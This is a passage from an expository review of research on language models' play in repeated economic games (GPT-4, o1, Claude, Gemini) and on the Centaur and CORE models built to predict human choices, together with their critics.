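One of the partners was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and scored nothing, then defected in every later round and scored 10 points each time, for a total of 90. If it had forgiven the partner and kept cooperating, it would have scored 8 points in each of those nine rounds, for a total of 72. Defecting therefore raised GPT-4's own score, but it left the partner with only the 10 points from the first round instead of 82, and lowered their combined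 score from 154 to 100.

Standard game theory also recommends defecting here. In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, since 10 beats 8 and 5 beats 0. Repeating the game doesn't change this, even though players can punish defection in later rounds, because both know that the tenth round is the last. Neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both will defect. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore earns no reward, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends back to the first round. Mutual defection is the equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Without a known last round, the argument fails and cooperation can be worthwhile.

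GPT-4 probably did not reason this way, because backward induction would have made it defect from the start. It cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a program that always cooperated, earning 80 points against the program when it could have had 100. Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4's play as unforgiving and selfish, though "unforgiving" fits these games better than "selfish". GPT-4 did exploit its partner when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate. It defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points.

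GPT-4's play remained unforgiving when the options were renamed or reordered, when the cover story changed, and when points became dollars. GPT-4 and its partner cooperated in more than a tenth of rounds only in two versions that paid in coins.

### Why GPT-4 did not take turns

The Battle of the Sexes, a game about a couple planning an evening, is a fairer test of whether GPT-4 plays badly. If both choose football, the player who prefers football gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often end up alternating between football and ballet.

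Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, beginning with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time. Their choices matched in five of the ten rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points. Self-interest doesn't justify this strategy, because taking turns would have earned GPT-4 10 points in five rounds and 7 in the other five, for a total of 85. Its partner would also have earned 85, instead of 35.

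GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were right from the fifth round on, and when it watched the same game as an outsider, they were right from the third. But it did not use these predictions when choosing its own moves. Schulz said in Helmholtz Munich's *AI Meets Game Theory* that in some cases the AI seemed "almost too rational for its own good". That description fits its play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game GPT-4 was not rational enough.

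### Two remedies, and a test with people

Small changes to the prompt reduced both failures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 began to cooperate again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving. If the partner does cooperate from then on, this is better for the pair, but GPT-4 earns fewer points than it would by defecting.

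For the Battle of the Sexes, they asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then took turns from the fifth round on and matched its partner in eight of ten rounds, which works out to 71 points instead of 50.

To test whether the prediction step helps with human partners, Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of each game. Their partner was ordinary GPT-4 in half the conditions and GPT-4 with the prediction step in the other half, and participants knew only that it might be a person or a machine. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher with the prompted version (coefficient 0.74, 95 per cent interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players chose the same option more often (0.33). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly (0.24, p = .01), but people's scores did not change detectably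 (0.10, p = .64).

Participants were also more likely to think the prompted version was human (0.54). The interval printed with that figure, 0.05 to 0.42, is probably a copying error, because it excludes 0.54 and is identical to the interval for joint cooperation. The experiment gives good evidence that the prediction step helps people and GPT-4 coordinate, but it did not test the hint about mistakes.

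### Reasoning models and free-riding

Thinking about the partner made GPT-4 more cooperative, but Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models that reason at length cooperated less. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 trials and its reasoning version in 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 100 without reasoning to 96 with it. DeepSeek's ordinary model cooperated only three times, which left little room for a decline.

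They also made GPT-4o itself reason. In a public goods game, four players each choose whether to put their points into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half of each point they contribute, but all four double their points if everyone contributes. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 33 per cent after 15 steps of reasoning.

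This need not contradict the games study. Social chain-of-thought prompting directs the model's attention to what its partner will do, whereas in one of Li and Shirado's examples, the reasoning steps GPT-4o generated for itself ended with securing its own interest. The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length, but neither study compared the two kinds of reasoning directly.

In a single round, defecting again earns the individual the most, so o1's behaviour there is not a mistake. The repeated game is more informative. Groups of four models played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be, so they could not reason backward from a known last round. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

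### Newer models disagree about cooperation

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reused the structure of Akata's prompts to test 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved fairly similarly in games of coordination and competition. In games of cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. By comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas.

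Cooperation also changed between model versions. It fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3. Which company developed a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or its ability to reason. This is consistent with Li and Shirado's experiment, in which reasoning had only a small effect on Claude.

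Models that look similar on average behave differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, a pattern consistent with waiting to defect until it could no longer be punished. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, far more than the 10 to 20 per cent usual among people. Affonso suggests that its training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but says that the model may also just not apply backward induction.

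Even cooperative models rarely forgave a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the second figure was 0.3 per cent. These averages include partners that always defect, against which forgiveness is pointless, so they do not show how the models would treat a partner that defects only once.

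The most capable models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed programs, with one trial of each pairing. GPT-5 Nano and the other cheaper models also played one another. Differences in partners could therefore explain some of the variation in overall cooperation between models, but not all of it, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even when its partner had just cooperated.

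## Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices

In the earlier studies, a language model took the participant's place. Schulz's group instead trained Centaur on the choices of real participants to predict what other people do, making it a tool for studying people. Centaur succeeds when its choices match theirs, including their mistakes. GPT-3 outperformed people on the slot machines, which would count against it as a model of human behavior.

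Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Most psychological theories cover one kind of task, so a theory of how people choose between gambles does not explain how they learn or plan. The paper makes three claims that need to be judged separately: that Centaur predicts people's choices, that it can do so in experiments unlike those it was trained on, and that it can help to explain the mind.

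### Ten million choices written out as text

The training data, called Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text. Each participant's transcript begins with the instructions and then records, trial by trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. This common format lets one model learn from memory tests, gambles and slot machines. The dataset omits experiments that lose too much when put into words. Most of the participants come from rich Western countries.

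Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The researchers froze all of these and attached small trainable parts, called adapters, to the model's layers. Each adapter changes a layer's output $Y$ as follows:

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

$X$ is the layer's input, $W$ holds the frozen weights, and $\alpha$ scales the adapter's contribution. The matrix $L_1$ compresses the input to eight numbers and $L_2$ expands them again. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million weights in $W$, but its adapter has only 128,000. In total, the adapters have 0.15 per cent as many parameters as Llama.

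Training counted only the model's errors on the participants' responses, so the adapters learned to predict choices and not the wording of instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Further passes led to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and predicts new data less accurately.

### Predicting new participants

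The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, and $N$ is the number of choices. Calculating $e^{-\text{NLL}}$ turns the score back into a typical probability per choice.

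| Model | NLL | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, in all but one of the experiments compared. Its uncertainty about a choice also tracked how long people took to choose more closely than the other models' uncertainty did.

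The comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage because each had one set of parameters for everybody, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, so a fast learner and a slow learner get different learning rates. Centaur could adapt its predictions to each person using the earlier choices in the transcript.

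In the original paper, Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, by having it predict each response without seeing the participant's other responses. Centaur then only matched the specialised models, which suggests that its lead in these experiments came from seeing the participant's earlier choices and not from a better account of how people make a single choice.

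Centaur predicts new participants' choices well in familiar experiments, and later work has confirmed that this kind of training is effective, even with smaller models. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. With larger adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted held-out participants' choices as well as their reproduction of Centaur did.

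### How much Centaur relies on the task

People often repeat themselves or alternate between options, so a model could predict many choices without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this objection in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. When they removed the task and left only the history of choices, Centaur still outperformed specialised models in some experiments. When they removed the history instead, Centaur did worse than those models in other experiments.

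In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) of Zhejiang University altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes this replacement as "Please choose option A".) Centaur did not follow the J instruction. With that instruction or with none, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and with the choices alone it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding instructions.

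The false order is a weaker test than it seems. It was followed by a full record of the participant Centaur had to predict, who had plainly not pressed J every time, so anyone reading the transcript would have good reason to disregard the order. Deleting the instructions also left a lot of information in place, since the record of one task, about planting trees, still described each tree and the points it earned. The choices-only condition is more revealing because it shows that sequences of key presses can carry a surprising amount of information. But Centaur did best with the intact prompt on every task, so it was using more than the sequence.

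Oh and Gobet tested the objection more widely, with eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each deletion:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Guessing among $k$ options scores $\ln k$, so $R$ is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. $R$ was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 when vague phrases such as "some points" replaced what participants had seen and won, and −0.26 with the choice history alone.

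These models therefore depend heavily on what happened in the experiment and only slightly on the instructions, which fits Liu and Ding's result but does not support their broad conclusion. The negative values should be interpreted with some caution. A model that only lacked information could still match random guessing, so doing worse suggests that the strange prompts also disrupted the models' predictions. A model trained on histories alone might do better. Even so, it is hard to maintain that Centaur ignores the task altogether.

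### New stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues tested generalisation in three increasingly difficult steps. The first changed the cover story of the two-step task, which Psych-101 contains with spaceships but not with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 on the magic-carpet version, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model (lower is better). The second step used a slot-machine game with three options, which the training data did not include. Centaur scored 0.42 and Llama 0.62. The specialised model, whose parameters came from a two-machine game, scored 0.98, barely better than guessing among three options.

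The hardest test was logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92, where lower is better, but these scores mean that the models typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of only 19 and 15 per cent. In six further experiments, including the games people had played against GPT-4, Centaur scored better than Llama in five. In the sixth, a long sequential decision task, the difference was not statistically significant.

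The carpet and three-machine tests show that Centaur can predict choices in tasks similar to those it was trained on. The group also tested it on many experiments that were outside its training data and less similar to it, using Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur predicted these better than its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect.

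Model size also matters. Oh and Gobet's eight main models scored almost the same on Psych-101 (0.509 to 0.537) but differed more on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 (0.788 to 1.033). Only three of their fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on these new experiments, so much of the ability to handle an unfamiliar task seems to come from the original language model.

Critics found limits to Centaur's resemblance to people by testing it on extreme versions of familiar tasks. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur a short-term memory test and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, according to the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025).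 Psych-101 includes a digit-recall task, so Centaur was trained on people's recall of lists of ordinary length, but it still did not develop a human memory limit.

The original paper claims that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. The digit test is a clear counterexample. Training on many experiments does still improve predictions in new ones, most reliably when they resemble the experiments used in training.

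### Centaur as a simulated participant

Binz and colleagues also suggested using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people, for example to find the design with the largest effect or estimate how many participants a study needs. This requires Centaur to simulate a whole sequence of choices, which is harder than predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones. If a player stays with one slot machine for fifty rounds, then switches to another for fifty more when the first stops paying, a program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be wrong only around the switch, but it would never switch if it played the game itself.

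The paper therefore includes simulations that fed Centaur's own choices back into the transcript. On the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and showed a similar amount of directed exploration, which GPT-3 had lacked. On the two-step task, as among real players, some simulated players were model-based, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two.

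Another test gave Centaur a task in which people had tried to predict the moves of either human players or an artificial player with matched statistics. The people had predicted the human players better. Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about the human players and 35 per cent about the artificial one. Live Science gives 64 per cent as the model's top accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure is for this task. Like the people, Centaur did worse with the artificial player, which a model built simply to predict well would have no reason to do.

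Namazova and colleagues got less encouraging results. In one of their tests, one slot machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after fifty rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning algorithm better than Llama did, but when it played on its own it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it chose the same machine throughout. On the horizon task, it did not show the difference between long and short games that the task is designed to detect. It also made many more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes.

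The horizon task is the most direct challenge to the original paper, because the card test was new to Centaur and the swapped-odds test compared it with an algorithm instead of people. On that task, Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine as the game went on. It is risky to design a study using a simulation that resembles people on one measure but not another, because the researcher won't know in advance which measure to trust.

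### A readable theory of product choice

The paper's best case for Centaur's scientific value is a small study of how people choose between two products. Four experts had rated each product as good or bad, and participants knew the experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe what participants were doing. In its generated explanation, people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most accurate expert if there is a tie.

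Written as a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how closely a model fits the data and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The rule beat the three strategies from the original study, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule evidently failed to capture some predictable part of people's choices.

To find out what, the researchers used scientific regret minimisation, a method that looks for choices an accurate but opaque model predicts well and a readable theory does not. It normally needs a huge dataset from the experiment in question to train the opaque model. Centaur was available ready-made, although the study had fewer than 100 participants. In the choices it picked out, people had gone against the majority of ratings and sided with a better expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend:

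$$\text{score}(x) = \sigma\,(w_{\text{best}} \cdot x) + (1-\sigma)\,(w_{\text{equal}} \cdot x)$$

The list $x$ contains a product's four ratings, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The weights $w_{\text{best}}$ are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the best expert counts most, while the weights $w_{\text{equal}}$ are the same for every expert. Each person has their own $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. If the first and last experts like product A, and all but the first like product B, then B has more good ratings, but a person whose $\sigma$ is above 0.8 will tend to choose A. The blend, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur.

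Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two simple rules rather than adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert, as the earlier view held. The mathematics doesn't support that contrast, because blending two weighted sums produces another weighted sum. With $\sigma$ at 0.9, for example, the experts' weights are 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. The new formula may just describe people who weigh the experts more unequally than the earlier model allowed. The method still worked as a search tool, since it led the researchers to a simple formula that predicts as well as a model with 70 billion parameters.

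### Prediction and explanation

In the case study, the formula provides the explanation, and Centaur only shows researchers where to look. Some of the publicity gave Centaur a larger role. The press release, which the NOMIS Foundation carried in *AI that thinks like us*, describes Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Binz was more careful in BBC Science Focus' *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, where he hoped that researchers could "later on" use such models to learn about the mind.

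*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, argues that successful prediction is not explanation, and that human-like answers would teach psychologists little even if Centaur gave them under every test. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as a clock with hands but works completely differently. He and his colleagues also criticize the tests for mostly measuring overall fit and seldom checking whether Centaur reproduces the particular effects that distinguish one theory from another.

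In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add that a theory must rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall just because time has passed. If the human data had shown that pattern, the same training would have made Centaur match it. Centaur's good fit therefore shows that behaviour has regularities, but not why it has these particular ones. Orr and colleagues work on cognitive architectures, which are programs that specify how memory, learning and action fit together. They praise Psych-101 and the collaboration behind it.

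They also argue that Centaur's generality is an illusion because all it does is predict the next piece of text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) develops the same point, arguing that every experiment is another text for Centaur to complete. This is a reasonable objection to calling Centaur a general model of cognition, but it doesn't make Centaur's predictions any less accurate, as that paper accepts.

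Brain imaging has given only weak evidence that Centaur works as people do. Binz and colleagues used the model's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, and Centaur's activity predicted them better than Llama's. The best match was in the left motor cortex. Participants answered with their right hands, so Centaur may have matched the scans there because it was good at predicting which button they would press. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that models without Centaur's training could reach similarly high agreement with brain data. Some also came close to Centaur's predictions of people's choices on the two-step task after receiving only a description of the task's structure.

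On the evidence so far, Centaur does not explain human cognition. The *Nature* paper's conclusion is a partial admission of this, since it leaves turning the model into a theory as the next step. Oh and Gobet sensibly suggest using such models in the meantime to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so that psychologists can see how far their theories fall short.

### From Centaur to a smaller model

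The 2026 work with Psych-201 also tested ordinary language models. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant made it worse at predicting people, and the gap was wider in newer models. In *CogBench*, models with RLHF were closer to people, but that study compared summary measures of behaviour, whereas Psych-201 tests the probability a model gives to each response. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality or diagnosis hardly improved its predictions. Chiron, the model in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), addresses individual differences by learning from people's own writing and questionnaire answers as well as from experiments.

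Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, come closest to answering the critics on explanation. Binz conceived and built the model, named CORE, and Schulz edited the paper and obtained the funding. They now call Centaur a black box, and they assembled CORE from principles that psychologists already accept. It has 452,608 parameters and stores what it reads in layers of memory. Each memory $H$ changes at every step $t$:

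$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\text{diag}(\alpha_t) + \text{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The forgetting factor $\alpha_t$ fades old contents, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the model stores something new. The key $k_t$ labels the memory for later retrieval. The stored value $v_t$ is the difference between the new input and what the model's memory predicted, so surprising inputs change the memory most.

On held-out sessions from 62 studies, CORE predicted people's choices better than Centaur in 47. Its total score is equivalent to giving each choice people made a typical probability of 64 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for Centaur. But CORE had trained on other participants in all of these studies, whereas Centaur had learned only from Psych-101. A fairer comparison is with a standard network of similar design trained on the same data, which CORE outperformed in all 62 studies. Neither comparison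 tests CORE on a new experiment, where Centaur's background knowledge should help most.

Binz and Schulz also ran the kind of test Bowers and Namazova had asked for. They had CORE complete experiments on its own and checked whether it reproduced 67 effects from the original studies. It reproduced 50, including all eleven on exploration but only seven of twelve on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. Removing the layered structure cut the total to 22, which is evidence that this structure helps produce the effects. CORE comes closer to an explanation than Centaur does, because researchers can remove a named part and see which behaviour disappears. But CORE still learns what to store and when to forget, and Binz and Schulz acknowledge that those computations remain uninterpretable.
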